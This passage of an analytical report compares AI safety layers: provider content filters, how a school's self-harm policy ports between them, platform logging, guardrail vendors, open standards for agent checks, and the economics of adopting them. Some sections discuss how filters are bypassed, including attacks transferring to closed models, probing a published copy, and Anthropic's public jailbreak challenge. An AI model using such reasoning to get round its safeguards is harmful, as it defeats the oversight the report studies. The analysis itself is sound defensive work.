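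| What the customer sets | Categories and thresholds | Which model retries a refused request | Everything, since the customer acts on the scores | A threshold for each category |
| Result | Filtered or masked text | A refusal, usually with a category but no score | Scores from 0 to 1, with no blocking | A blocked answer, with scores |

Google's documentation lists its adjustable filters as off by default for Gemini 2.5 Flash and later models, but an example further down the same page marks "medium and above" as the default. A developer who trusted the example could launch a product with no filter for dangerous content. The developer couldn't spot the mistake from the filter's scores, because Google returns none when a filter is off. Google's filters for child sexual abuse material and sensitive personal data can't be adjusted.

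OpenAI's model answers as usual, and the scores come with the answer. If the application streams the answer, the scores arrive only after the last word, so a customer who wants to stop harmful text has to hold back the whole answer until then. If the check fails, the customer gets an error instead of the scores and has to decide whether to show the unchecked answer or block it. Anthropic's classifiers can cut off an answer partway through, and the customer is then supposed to discard the part that has already arrived.

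The three companies' categories overlap only in part. Google's hate speech, harassment and sexually explicit content have rough counterparts at OpenAI, but OpenAI also has two categories for violence, which Google's list lacks. None of Anthropic's four named categories appears on either list. These differences arise partly because the products have different purposes. Anthropic's named categories mostly cover a few kinds of serious misuse, while OpenAI's endpoint is a general tool for moderating content. OpenAI also checks for biological misuse, but in a separate system.

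One of Anthropic's categories protects its business by covering requests that could help develop competing AI models, which its commercial terms restrict. Anthropic acknowledges that harmless machine-learning work can also trigger it. A competitor would have no use for this rule, so it is unlikely to appear in any shared list.

### Moving a self-harm policy

Suppose a school runs a study assistant for teenagers on an OpenAI model. The assistant must never give instructions for self-harm. If a pupil writes about wanting to hurt themselves, the pupil should get a helpline number and a counsellor should get an alert. A pupil writing an essay about *Romeo and Juliet* should get ordinary help.

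OpenAI's endpoint suits this policy because it gives separate scores for self-harm instructions, self-harm intent, and general depiction or encouragement of self-harm. The school blocks answers that score above 0.3 for instructions and alerts the counsellor to messages that score above 0.5 for intent. It logs all three scores but doesn't act on the general one, so that essays pass. The school then moves to another provider.

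| Part of the policy | At Google | At Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Block instructions | "Dangerous content", which covers much else | No category of its own |
| Detect a pupil's intent | No equivalent | No equivalent |
| Let essays through | Depends on the setting for all dangerous content | No setting |
| Thresholds of 0.3 and 0.5 | Three blocking levels | None |
| Log three scores | Probability and severity of dangerous content | Category and explanation, no score |

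Google Cloud defines dangerous content as content that "promotes or enables access to harmful goods, services, and activities". A strict setting might block self-harm instructions, but it would also apply to answers about chemistry or drugs. Losing the counsellor's alerts would be a bigger problem. The adjustable filters score the model's answers, not the pupil's messages, and a pupil in distress isn't promoting anything. The alerts would stop without any error message.

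The thresholds don't convert from one system to another either. Google sorts its scores into negligible, low, medium and high. In its sample outputs, a probability of 0.23 is negligible and 0.72 is medium, so it's unclear where 0.3 would fall. Knowing the exact boundary wouldn't help much, because two classifiers can give the same sentence very different scores. Google's default method also considers severity, which OpenAI doesn't score.

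The school would have to find new settings by testing. Suppose it has 2,000 harmless answers from the old system, of which OpenAI's check flagged 20. It runs them through Google's filter, and the strictest setting flags 120 while the next one flags 8. No setting matches the old rate, so the school must accept either more false alarms or, probably, more misses. It would also need a set of harmful answers to measure how many each setting misses.

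Even within one provider, the same score can mean different things in different categories. OpenAI reports an AUPRC of 0.826 for self-harm intent and 0.673 for self-harm instructions. AUPRC summarises how well a classifier catches bad cases without flagging harmless ones, with 1 being perfect. It tends to be lower for categories that are rare in the test data, which may explain part of the gap.

The scores can also change later. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind its endpoint and warns that customers may need to recalibrate their thresholds. Google doesn't update the filter of a model it has already released, but it may change the filter in the next version. The school would therefore need to retest OpenAI's endpoint regularly, and Google's filter whenever the school switched models.

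The school can't set a threshold for Anthropic's classifiers. A refusal related to self-harm might be labeled "general_harms" or have no category at all. Named categories come with a sentence of explanation, but the wording can change, so software shouldn't rely on it. A refusal arrives as a normal response, so a program that checks for errors would miss it. The model's own refusals have the same stop reason as the classifiers' refusals. Claude may well respond kindly and sensibly to a pupil in distress without any classifier, but that answer would look like any other in the log.

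Amazon lets customers ban topics, so the school could try banning self-harm. But a single ban would probably treat the essay, the instructions and the plea for help the same way.

### Can the school keep its old filter?

The school could avoid much of this work by changing the model but keeping the filter. OpenAI's endpoint scores standalone text, so technically the school could run its assistant on Gemini and still send every message to OpenAI for scoring. Two companies would then receive the pupils' messages, and an outage at either could interrupt the service.

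Amazon's guardrails also work with models from elsewhere, as does Model Armor, a paid Google service. Google Cloud's *Safety (Responsible AI)* says that Model Armor can protect applications running on other clouds. Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* explains that, when connected to Gemini, the service screens both prompts and answers, and an administrator can apply its settings to a whole project. These services are evidence against a claim by the gateway vendor Traefik, reported by Help Net Security, that cloud providers' own tools work only in a single cloud. Traefik sells a competing product that combines its own pattern rules with detectors from Microsoft, Nvidia and IBM.

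A converter makes it easier to combine several vendors' detectors. *OpenAI Moderation*, a page in Mozilla.ai's documentation, describes the any-guardrail library's wrapper for OpenAI's classifier. The wrapper keeps OpenAI's 13 categories, so a developer who switched to a classifier with different categories would still have to rewrite the policy, even if the code that calls the classifier hardly changed.

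A policy written in plain language is easier to move between judges. Google suggests using Gemini itself to filter prompts and answers, and the school could give its rules to Gemini or any other LLM judge as a page of text. The school would still have to measure the new judge's errors, because judges given the same instructions can differ a lot, as Yang found when testing them on agent actions.

The provider's own layer stays in place under all of these options. If the school moved to a Claude model with classifiers, those classifiers would still check its requests, whatever filter the school added.

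### When a platform adds its own checks

Customers can buy Claude from Anthropic or through a cloud platform, which may add its own safety layer. Google runs a classifier on requests to all the Claude models it hosts, looking for images that may show child sexual abuse. Google Cloud's *Safety classifiers for Claude in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* describes this classifier as separate from the filters that come with Anthropic's models. It checks only the images in a request, not the model's answer. When it blocks a request, the customer gets a message in Google's format, so software written to handle Anthropic's refusals has to recognise Google's as well.

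A model can also lose features when another company manages the service. Anthropic can automatically retry a refused request on another of its models within a single call. This works on Anthropic's own service and on the version of Claude that Anthropic manages on Google Cloud. Customers of the version that Google manages have to set up the retry in their own software.

The platform may also keep records that the developer's terms don't mention. For most models, Google Cloud may log prompts when its classifiers flag something suspicious, and it keeps them for up to 90 days. For outside models that it designates as "Advanced AI", it logs every prompt and every answer. Ansari gives a retention period of 60 days for these logs, which matches the 27 May 2026 version of Google Cloud's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum*. Google Cloud cut the limit to 30 days in the 30 July version.

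In August 2026, Google Cloud's list of designated models included only Anthropic models. By late November, it also included every version of OpenAI's GPT Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna. The list covers all versions of Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, but covers newer Opus and Sonnet models only when a customer uses them in Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program.

Under the addendum, Google stores the logs outside the customer's account, and authorised staff may read them if necessary. Customers can't encrypt the logs with their own keys. Some developers offer an exemption to customers they approve. But for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic requires customers on Google's platform to share the data with Anthropic too.

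Google sets less strict terms for one of its own models, Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive). Logs for that model stay inside the customer's environment for up to 30 days, and customers with a Google Cloud master agreement are exempt from human review by default.

Ansari points out that both companies' rules apply to such a request, so the developer's documentation doesn't fully describe what happens to it. For example, a hospital that compared only the developers' privacy terms could choose a model and later discover that the platform keeps every conversation for a month.

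### One model sold with different safeguards

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. According to a summary of the launch by Aesop Academy (2026), they have the same capabilities and price. Fable has safety classifiers and is generally available, while Mythos comes without them and is available only to approved customers, so Anthropic relies more on choosing its customers for Mythos. Customers who use Mythos through Google's platform are normally also subject to full logging.

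The same arrangement seems to continue in version 5.1. Anthropic lists Fable 5.1 among the models with classifiers, but not Mythos 5.1. Only these two models can read the reasoning that Fable 5.1 saves during a conversation. This is consistent with Anthropic selling one underlying model with two sets of safeguards, although it doesn't rule out other differences.

The safety layer can also change which model a Fable customer is using. If the customer has turned on automatic retries, a refused request may go to a less capable model such as Claude Opus 4.8, and the response names the model that answered. Later requests in that conversation usually go straight to the second model for about an hour. A biologist whose harmless question triggers the classifier could therefore get Opus for the next hour, although Anthropic bills that work at Opus's lower rate.

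Anthropic charges for some requests that a classifier refuses before the model has written anything. It charges if the category is biology, rival AI models or extraction of reasoning, but not if it is cyber or general. Anthropic says it charges to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards, and that it measures few false alarms in the categories it bills. Aesop Academy gives Fable 5's price as $10 per million tokens of input. At that price, a refused biology request that filled the model's million-token memory would cost the customer about $10, and a retry would cost extra.

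A safety test of Fable measures the model and its classifiers together, so the result doesn't apply to Mythos. A shared layer with one fixed set of limits wouldn't suit both products, because the people approved to use Mythos are supposed to get answers that Fable's classifiers would block.

### Who owns the independent products?

Customers can also buy a layer from a company that doesn't sell models. On 20 November 2026, the Agent Security Index listed 102 tools for securing AI agents:

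| Category | Tools |
|---|---|
| Guardrails and prompt filters | 17 |
| MCP gateways and scanners | 17 |
| Platforms that find and monitor agents | 23 |
| Red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) and evaluation | 16 |
| Agents' identities and permissions | 16 |
| Audit and logging | 13 |

The total is higher than the number of safety layers because it includes other products, such as red-teaming tools, which test a system but don't normally stand between it and its users. The index also includes products that are no longer maintained. LLM Guard's developers archived it in July 2026, and the code of Vigil, another filter, was last updated in January 2024.

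The index checks each listing against the vendor's website. This can confirm what the vendor claims about a product, but not how well it works. The index lists laboratory results as "pending" for all 17 guardrails.

The index lists 42 tools as open source and 28 as acquired or owned by a parent company. The groups overlap, since LLM Guard is in both. The other 74 tools aren't all from independent start-ups, because the ownership label leaves out products that large companies sell under their own names, such as Amazon's guardrails.

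The entries for the 17 guardrails give a clearer picture of ownership:

| Owner | Tools | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as acquired or parent-owned | 6 | Lakera Guard (Check Point), Prompt Security (SentinelOne), CalypsoAI (F5) |
| Other products of established companies | 8 | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia, Cloudflare, Akamai, Fortinet |
| The rest | 3 | Lasso Security, NeuralTrust, Vigil |

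Fourteen of the 17 therefore come from established companies or have a parent company, and one of the other three, Vigil, looks abandoned. Guardrails may be further along in this process than other kinds of tool, since the index labels 35% of them as acquired or parent-owned, compared with 26% of the other 85 tools.

Several companies that bought safety-layer products have absorbed them into their own ranges. Lakera Guard is now Check Point AI Guardrails, SentinelOne has built Prompt Security into its main security platform, and CalypsoAI's web address leads to F5. Fortinet has its own gateway, which it now also offers as a cloud service to owners of its firewalls. A company that already uses one of these suppliers can add an AI safety layer without finding a new vendor, but doing so gives it another reason to stay with that supplier.

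Newcomers still have some room to enter the market. In September 2026, Lasso announced a $30 million funding round and a guard that, by the company's own measurements, takes under five milliseconds per decision on ordinary processors.

We can't tell from a count of products how concentrated their use is. One of the 17 guardrails might handle more traffic than all the others combined, and a free tool could have thousands of users or none. The evidence for concentration is therefore about who owns the products, and it is strongest for guardrails.

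Check Point and F5 each bought a guardrail company, but customers still can't assume that policies written for one company's product will work in the other's. Safety layers also differ in what they inspect. Check Point's guard screens the descriptions of an agent's tools, while OpenAI's moderation scores cover a tool's inputs and outputs but not its description. Further takeovers could leave customers with fewer suppliers without making it easier to switch between them.

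## Which parts are becoming open common standards?

Open standards are most developed for the parts of a safety layer that carry messages and least developed for the parts that evaluate them. A gateway can reach most models and tools through a few widely used interfaces, but a company that wants to use its harm categories or verdicts in another product mostly has to translate them itself.

| Part of the layer | Main open effort | Steward | Status in late 2026 |
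|---|---|---|---|
| Requests to models | OpenAI's request format | OpenAI | Widely copied, but not the only one |
| Calls to tools | MCP | Agentic AI Foundation | Widely used |
| Messages between agents | Agent2Agent | Linux Foundation | Available, with several rivals |
| Telemetry | Conventions for generative AI | OpenTelemetry | In use, but unfinished |
| Gateway code | agentgateway, Agent Router | Agentic AI Foundation | In use, with two overlapping projects |
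| Verdict format | AARTS, Agent Control Specification | Gen Digital, Microsoft | Draft and beta |
| Policy language | Rego | Open Policy Agent | Mature, with several rivals |
| Harm categories | Hazard list | MLCommons | Some guard models use it |
| Tests of reliability | Separate benchmarks and tools | No single steward | No common test |

Telemetry is data that software sends out about its own operation. The Agentic AI Foundation belongs to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects.

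### Connecting to models, tools and other agents

When Bloomberg's engineers began connecting to outside models, they found that each provider had its own request format and login method. In the summer of 2024 they took the problem to the developers of Envoy, the open-source proxy that PayPal's gateway also uses. This led to a gateway now called Agent Router. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Envoy AI Gateway becomes Agent Router and joins AAIF* (2026) explains that programs send requests in OpenAI's format and the router translates them for each provider. To switch models, a developer may only have to change the model name in the request.

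OpenAI designed its format for its own service, and it became the standard because other companies copied it, without any vote. OpenAI can therefore still change it at will, and those companies would then have to update their versions. Snowflake's *Full-Stack Agent Tracing with Cortex AI Gateway* says model serving has converged on three formats, OpenAI's Chat Completions and Responses and Anthropic's Messages, and Snowflake's gateway accepts all three. A gateway therefore still needs converters, but only a few.

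Translating responses between companies' formats can lose safety information. Anthropic's refusals usually include a category, such as biology. When a gateway translates a refusal into another company's format, that format may have no field for the category, so the application receives only an indication that there was no answer.

Anthropic created MCP, the protocol for connecting agents to tools, but the Agentic AI Foundation's *agentgateway Joins AAIF as an Open Gateway for Agentic AI Infrastructure* now lists it among the foundation's own standards. Organizations other than Anthropic have adopted it. Both of the foundation's gateways support it, Snowflake's gateway logs MCP calls, and the Agent Security Index has a category for MCP gateways and scanners.

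Agent2Agent (A2A) lets agents from different makers exchange messages. Google gave it to the Linux Foundation in June 2025, according to Open Source For You's *Linux Foundation Strengthens Open Source Agentic AI With Solo.io’s Agentgateway*. A2A has more competition than MCP. *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence* (Chen, Ye and Wang, 2025) also covers the Agent Communication Protocol, the Agent Network Protocol and Agent Spec, and lists the governance of such standards as an open problem in the field.

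A common protocol is not enough to make agents safe. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2025) argues that each interface that lets an agent do more also gives attackers another way in. It says an open network of agents needs standard protocols, but also a way to register and find agents, a way to vet the resources they use, and somebody to oversee the network.

### Logs that other companies' tools can read

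OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines how programs record their activity. Its conventions for generative AI name the fields in a log, such as the model the program requested and the number of tokens it used. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* follows one question through a coding assistant. The log has an entry for the whole task and, beneath it, one for each call to a model or tool. By default, the log omits the text of prompts and answers because they may contain sensitive data.

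Products from rival companies can already export data through OpenTelemetry, including Microsoft's Copilot in VS Code, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. Smith (2026), in *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack*, reports that Anthropic also began a public beta in October 2026 that sends records of agents' work from its developer platform to customers' monitoring tools. Groves (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI in the wild*, names Datadog (his employer) and Grafana among the companies that receive such data and build dashboards around OpenTelemetry's conventions.

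Two products can both send valid OpenTelemetry data and still describe the same model call differently. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) describes the transport as mature but the field names as still changing. The conventions moved to their own repository in June 2026 and had no official release there by 21 August. Greptime (2026) found no public timetable for declaring them stable.

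For example, version 1.37 of OpenTelemetry's conventions replaced the field "gen_ai.system" with "gen_ai.provider.name". *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* tells developers whose products follow version 1.36 or earlier to keep sending the old names by default and offer the newer ones as an option. This keeps existing dashboards working, but it also keeps both names in use. If a company makes 100,000 model calls a month and 40,000 come from tools that use the old name, a report that counts only the new name will show 60,000 calls. The company may then wrongly conclude that the other 40,000 bypassed its gateway.

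Someone also has to apply the conventions to each agent framework and update that work when the framework changes. This still took substantial engineering time in November 2026, according to OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026). The project is testing whether AI agents can do much of this work, with engineers reviewing the plan and the code.

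The conventions also define a record for the result of an evaluation, with a score, a label and an explanation. They don't define what a score of 0.8 means, because that depends on whatever produced it. A Microsoft software library records more detail, logging a guardrail's decision along with the category, severity and score of each risk it found. But it stores those findings under an event name that begins with "microsoft", so another vendor's dashboard could display them only if its developers had added support for that name.

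### Two open gateways in one foundation

The software company Solo.io created agentgateway in March 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation that August. The project moved to the Agentic AI Foundation on 4 June 2026 (agentgateway, 2026). Its makers told the Agentic AI Foundation that neutral governance mattered to contributors and users. A company may hesitate to build on a gateway if a competitor can change its licence or direction.

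The foundation counts more than 300 active contributors to agentgateway from over 60 organisations, including Microsoft, Red Hat and Salesforce. This is good evidence of outside interest, but a company can contribute code without running the gateway in production. The evidence of use is clearer for Agent Router, which joined the same foundation in September 2026. Its eleven listed adopters include Bloomberg and Tencent Cloud. Five companies share its nine maintainer seats, and none has a majority. Since releasing version 1.0 in June, its developers have promised that later 1.x releases will remain compatible.

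Both gateways route requests to models and tools, hold credentials and enforce spending limits. One neutral foundation now hosts both, though they remain separate products. An operator can read and modify the code of either, but can't assume that a configuration written for one will work in the other.

The code also comes without a finished safety policy. Agentgateway, for instance, includes "prompt guards", but the operator has to decide what they should look for, so two hospitals running identical copies could block quite different things.

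### Attempts at a common verdict

Many coding agents now have "hooks", points where outside software can inspect an action and stop it. Resilient Cyber names Claude Code, Cursor, Windsurf, Cline, GitHub Copilot and OpenClaw, and says their makers arrived at the idea independently. But the hooks differ in the information they expose.

Gen Digital, the company behind Norton antivirus, discovered this when it connected its security engine to several of these platforms. *Introducing AARTS* (Křoustek, 2026) gives the example of an agent about to install a malicious software package. One platform reports the package's name, its source and whether the user asked for it. Another supplies only the text of the command, and a third reports nothing. The same engine could stop the package on the first platform but not on the third.

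In March 2026 Gen published a draft called AARTS, the AI Agent Runtime Safety Standard, to fix this. The platform that runs the agent sends an event to a security engine before a risky step. A small adapter translates the platform's terms, so Cursor's "terminal" and Claude Code's "bash" both become "shell". The engine returns "allow", "deny" or "ask", along with a threat category, severity, confidence level and explanation, and the platform enforces the decision.

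The AARTS draft defines 19 hooks, but a platform can meet the basic level of conformance with two, one at the start of a session and one before each tool call. The next level adds five more. A buyer would need to know which level a platform meets, because "conforms to AARTS" could mean that the engine checks an agent's tool calls but not the plugins it loads.

Microsoft has a competing design, the Agent Control Specification (ACS). Suppose an agent may send email only inside the company. Its developers write one file that sets a rule to run just before a tool call. The software collects the recipient's address and any other context the rule needs. If the address is outside the company, the rule returns "deny" and the host program blocks the email. The same file gives the same result in Python and Node programs.

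That is useful to a company whose teams work in different languages. It is weaker evidence that the specification is clear enough for others to implement, because both versions run the same core code from Microsoft. A better test would be whether another company could build its own version from the specification alone and get the same verdicts.

| | AARTS | ACS |
|---|---|---|
| Version | 0.1, a draft | 0.3.1, a beta |
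| Points where a check can run | 19 | 8 |
| Possible verdicts | Allow, deny, ask | Allow, warn, deny, escalate |
| If the check fails | Allow the action and log the failure | Block the action |

A converter from Microsoft's system to AARTS would have to replace "warn", which AARTS lacks. If it turned "warn" into "allow", nobody would see the warning. If it turned "warn" into "ask", the user would have to approve an action that Microsoft's system would have let through. With no user present, AARTS treats "ask" as "deny", so the converted warning could stop an overnight job.

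The two designs also handle failed checks differently. If the check times out just before an agent emails a customer's file, a platform that follows AARTS lets the email go out, while one that follows ACS doesn't. Křoustek defends letting actions proceed when a check fails ("failing open") in developers' tools, where delays are disruptive, but expects companies to want a different setting in some environments.

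Neither format shows much sign of use outside the company that wrote it. Gen's announcement names no outside adopter. Microsoft's includes a statement of support from CrewAI, which makes a framework for building agents, but endorsing a specification takes less work than rebuilding a product around it. Gen argues that proprietary guardrails alone can't secure agents at scale. That may be right, but Gen also makes a security engine that works better when other companies' platforms report more events.

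Autonomous Action Runtime Management, or AARM, has gone further in winning adopters. The compliance company Vanta donated it to the Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit. AARM sets out what a product must do to control agents' actions, and gives buyers a shared vocabulary for comparing vendors. Version 1.0 was published in February 2026, and Cloud Security Alliance (2026) calls it stable. In August the gateway vendor Airia (2026) announced that its product conforms and that this had been independently verified. AARM therefore has at least one outside adopter, although the evidence here is Airia's own press release. Because AARM covers what a product does and not the format of its rules, two conforming products may still be unable to read each other's rules.

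A government body could eventually choose among these designs or prompt the companies to merge them. NIST, the US standards agency, announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. It covers industry-led standards, open protocols, and research on agent security and identity, a much broader scope than a format for verdicts.

### One call for many guard models

Mozilla.ai took a quicker route for guard models by writing converters for existing ones. Guards differ in how their input must be prepared and in the form of their results. *Introducing any-guardrail* describes a library that hides these differences. A developer names a guard, calls the "validate" function with some text, and gets back an object with a "valid" field. To try another guard, the developer changes the name and supplies any settings the new guard needs.

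The library's main advantage over a new standard is that it works without any agreement among the companies that make the guards. At first it covered only open-source guards, but it now also has a wrapper for OpenAI's moderation classifier. It is especially useful for testing, since a school could run the same 2,000 harmless answers through five guards without writing a separate connection for each.

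The shared field gives little information about what a guard checked. "Valid" from a hate-speech filter means that the filter found no hate speech, but the text may still contain a patient's address. Mozilla.ai reports a common complaint that a guard's categories don't match those a company needs. It plans to make guards easier to retrain for a particular use, but each retrained guard would then have its own definition of harmful content.

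### Policy languages without a shared vocabulary

Languages for writing access rules are older than AI gateways, and several are open and mature. Open Policy Agent, the decision engine that PayPal's gateway uses, has rules written in Rego, which ACS also supports. Agentgateway uses the Common Expression Language, which Google developed. Amazon developed Cedar, another of these languages.

These languages can express a rule such as "interns may not issue refunds above $100". But as Microsoft points out in its explanation of ACS, they don't specify when to check an agent's work, what history to give the rule, or how to enforce the result. The history matters because posting a meeting summary to a chat channel may be harmless, but may be a leak if the agent has already read a confidential document. A Rego rule can catch this if other software records what the agent read and passes that record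 to the rule.

Two gateways that both use Rego may still be unable to share a rule. One might store the agent's history under "prior_tool_calls" and the other under "session.events". If the rule refers to a field that doesn't exist, it may never match, and the gateway may let everything through without an error. ACS is meant to prevent this by fixing the overall structure of the input, but the host program still supplies most of the history, so developers of different host programs would also have to agree on those names.

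### Harm categories and tests

MLCommons, an industry consortium, publishes a list of hazards for its AILuminate safety benchmark. Version 1.0, from December 2024, has twelve categories, including violent crimes, hate and sexual exploitation of children. Meta based the categories of Llama Guard 3 on this list. So when Cloudflare's gateway labels a question about stealing company data "non-violent crimes", that name comes from MLCommons rather than Cloudflare or Meta.

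The list therefore has adopters, but the differences between Google's, OpenAI's and Anthropic's categories show that it is far from universal. Even guards that use the same category name may disagree about what it covers. Under "specialised advice", for example, one guard might flag a general explanation of pensions while another flags only a recommendation to buy a particular fund.

ROOST, a nonprofit founded in 2025, shares safety tools instead of trying to settle on one list. It worked with OpenAI to test gpt-oss-safeguard, the model that judges content against a policy written by its operator. It also hosts Osprey, a rules engine that began at Discord, the chat company. These tools let a small forum build its own filter without starting from scratch, but they don't make its verdicts comparable with those of a forum that wrote a different policy.

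Safety layers have no common reliability test. AILuminate grades a model's answers, so it doesn't measure the miss rate or false-alarm rate of a separate filter. Microsoft (2026) offers RAMPART, an open-source tool for testing agents during development. Engineers describe a scenario, connect the agent, and check what it did, which should help them notice when a change has broken a safeguard. But each team writes scenarios for the risks it worries about, so results from different teams can't be compared.

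Conformance also doesn't guarantee accuracy. A platform could reach the highest level of AARTS by reporting every event to a security engine that misses half of all attacks. To compare engines, a tester would need to run them on the same harmful and harmless cases and set them to the same false-alarm rate, as Karne did with seven monitors. Some of the cases would have to stay private so that developers couldn't train on them. MLCommons already keeps some of its prompts private, so doing the same for filters looks feasible.

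### Open in which sense?

A vendor can call a layer open for several reasons. An open specification lets anyone read and implement the design. Open code lets anyone inspect and modify the program. Open weights let people download a trained model's parameters and run it themselves. Open governance gives people outside the original company a say in changes.

Gpt-oss-safeguard has open weights, but OpenAI controls its development. A hospital can run the model on its own servers and keep the same version for years, which avoids the unannounced model switches that Yang found with hosted judges. If that version keeps misreading a type of medical note, the hospital can rewrite its policy or retrain its copy, but OpenAI alone decides how to train the next release.

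ACS has an open specification and open code under the permissive MIT licence, and its developers invite contributions, but it remains part of a Microsoft toolkit. If Microsoft took it in an unwelcome direction, other companies could continue from a copy, but there would then be two versions. Agent Router has open code and shared control, which makes such a split less likely. Anyone can follow the public documentation for OpenAI's request format, but OpenAI still controls the format.

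A product can also follow an open specification while its code stays private. Customers can read the requirements but have to trust the vendor's or an outside assessor's claim that the code meets them.

### Should companies publish their filters?

Publishing a filter lets outsiders find its mistakes and try to repair them. Karne could expose the gaps in Meta's Llama Guard 3 and retrain Qwen3Guard because both are open. The retrained guard missed less but raised more false alarms. An operator might reject that trade-off, but at least it knows what the trade-off is. Nobody outside Anthropic can run the same experiment on Anthropic's classifiers.

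Outsiders also help find dangers in the code around the filter. PyPI learned of the poisoned LiteLLM versions from users who had examined what they installed. NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* argues more generally that defenders solve the hardest problems by learning from each other openly and quickly. NVIDIA gives away security software for agents, including a program that restricts what an agent can see and do. It also sells the chips that agents run on, so it has a commercial interest in more people using agents.

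Attackers can learn from a published filter too. In 2023, Zou and colleagues found that attacks developed on open models often worked on closed ones, though the success rate varied widely between models. They tested models rather than separate filters, but the result suggests that studying a public filter may help an attacker get past a secret one. Keeping a filter secret would then offer limited protection if similar ones are public.

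A hosted filter also lets its operator notice repeated attempts to bypass it and respond. Anthropic charges for some refused requests, partly to discourage large-scale probing, and it can close accounts. Neither measure affects someone who tests a downloaded copy of a filter.

Suppose each harmful request has an independent 10% chance of getting past a filter. If the operator closes an account after three refusals, an attacker with one account has a 27% chance of success, and an attacker with two has a 47% chance. If the filter is published, an attacker can test requests on a private copy, and 20 attempts give an 88% chance of finding one that passes. Outsiders' repairs would have to cut the chance per attempt from 10% to about 1.6% for publication to leave the attacker with one account no better off. Real attempts aren't independent, so these figures only roughly indicate how much repairs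 would need to improve the filter.

The trade-off in publishing a filter changes when nobody is trying to beat it. An agent about to delete the wrong folder doesn't study the rules to get around them, so any repair that lowers the miss rate is a gain. The case for publishing is therefore strong for filters that mostly catch accidents, and much weaker for filters meant to stop AI systems from helping with biological weapons.

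A company can publish its interfaces and still keep its rules private. AARTS and ACS describe where a check runs and how it reports a verdict, and an attacker would learn little from this about what the check looks for. Common interfaces would let customers replace a private filter without rebuilding everything around it, but they would still have to measure the new filter's errors themselves.

Companies can also let outsiders attack a filter without giving them a copy. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to try to get past a demonstration of its classifiers, and four participants got through all eight levels. Participants could report failures for Anthropic to learn from, while Anthropic kept control of the filter and was the only one able to fix it.

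## When do companies adopt a shared layer instead of their own?

A company that wants a safety layer can build one (as PayPal did), buy a vendor's proprietary version, or join a layer that many other companies use. Joining becomes more attractive as more companies do it, so the first companies are the hardest to attract. Economists have studied this problem in telephones, computers and video games since the 1980s. Their models fit safety layers fairly well, except that the people a safety layer protects often don't pay for it.

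### Network effects and switching costs

A product has network effects if each user gets more from it when others use it too. *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) describes several sources of these effects. A telephone is worth more when more people have one, a popular computer attracts more software, and a common make of car is easier to get repaired.

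A telephone becomes more useful as more people own one. Safety layers have little of this direct effect, since a layer protects a hospital just as well if no other hospital runs it. As with computers and cars, the benefits of wide use are mostly indirect. If many companies use the same layer, a rule that one hospital writes also works at the next, a tool supplier has to connect only once, and new engineers may already know how to run it. These effects are probably much weaker than a telephone's. Wide use also has a drawback, because attackers gain more from studying a layer that many companies share.

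Switching costs are whatever a company spends or loses by changing products. The school that moved its self-harm policy to another provider needed new thresholds and tests, and it lost the counsellor's alerts.

Buyers also have to guess how many others will join. In Katz and Shapiro's model, buyers pay according to how large they expect the network to become. When rival products are incompatible, the same costs and tastes can lead to several outcomes. If buyers expect one seller to dominate, they will pay more for its product, and it dominates as a result.

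### A simple model of the decision

The following model is an illustration with invented numbers. A company adopts the shared layer if

a + bn > c + v.

Here, *a* is what the shared layer is worth to a company if no others use it, *b* is the extra benefit if everyone uses it, and *n* is the share of companies already using it. The cost of switching is *c*, and *v* is the value of the private variant the company would give up. *a*, *b*, *c* and *v* are in the same units, such as hundreds of thousands of dollars over several years.

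With a = 2, b = 10, c = 3 and v = 4, the condition is 2 + 10n > 7, so a company joins only if n, the share of companies using the shared layer, is above one half. At 40%, the left side is 6, which is less than 7, and the company stays out. At 60% it is 8, so the company joins, which raises n and makes joining more attractive to the next company.

If every company joined the shared layer, each would end up with 9 after paying to switch, compared with 4 if none joined. But a company that joined alone would pay 3 for something worth 2, so no company wants to go first.

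A new company has no old layer to replace, so its c is zero and it joins once n passes 20%. A fast-growing market can therefore tip towards the shared layer even if established companies refuse to move at first, as long as enough newcomers join to raise n above one half.

*Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (Farrell and Saloner, 1985) explains how an industry can get stuck with an inferior standard when a better one is available. If companies are unsure what the others want, they may all wait, even if they would all gain by switching. Farrell and Saloner call this "excess inertia". It can't happen if the companies have identical preferences and complete information, because the last company would switch once all the others had, the one before it can foresee this and would switch too, and so on back to the first.

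Standards bodies can reduce this uncertainty. *Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) points out that most can't force anyone to use a standard, but their approval may signal that members intend to adopt it. The Cloud Security Alliance's backing for AARM could help in this way, regardless of how good the text is.

Liebowitz and Margolis think economists have exaggerated the problem, because ownership and contracts can resolve many network effects. In the illustration, an owner of the shared layer could pay each early adopter enough to make joining worthwhile. The payment would start at 5 and fall to zero once half the companies had joined. Payments would average 1.25 across all companies, and each company would be better off by 5 once all had joined. The owner could recover the money by charging more later.

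Paying early adopters and recovering the money from later profits may well make a layer common, but that layer belongs to one company. A foundation that gives its software away has no later profits to draw on. Some of the things that make a layer common can therefore make it less open.

### The answer can differ from part to part

A company can adopt only part of a shared layer. For example, it could use a shared interface for tool calls but keep its own rules for judging those calls.

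| | a | b | c | v | Share needed before a company joins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interface for tool calls | 2 | 10 | 2 | 1 | 10% |
| Harm categories and rules | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | Never joins |

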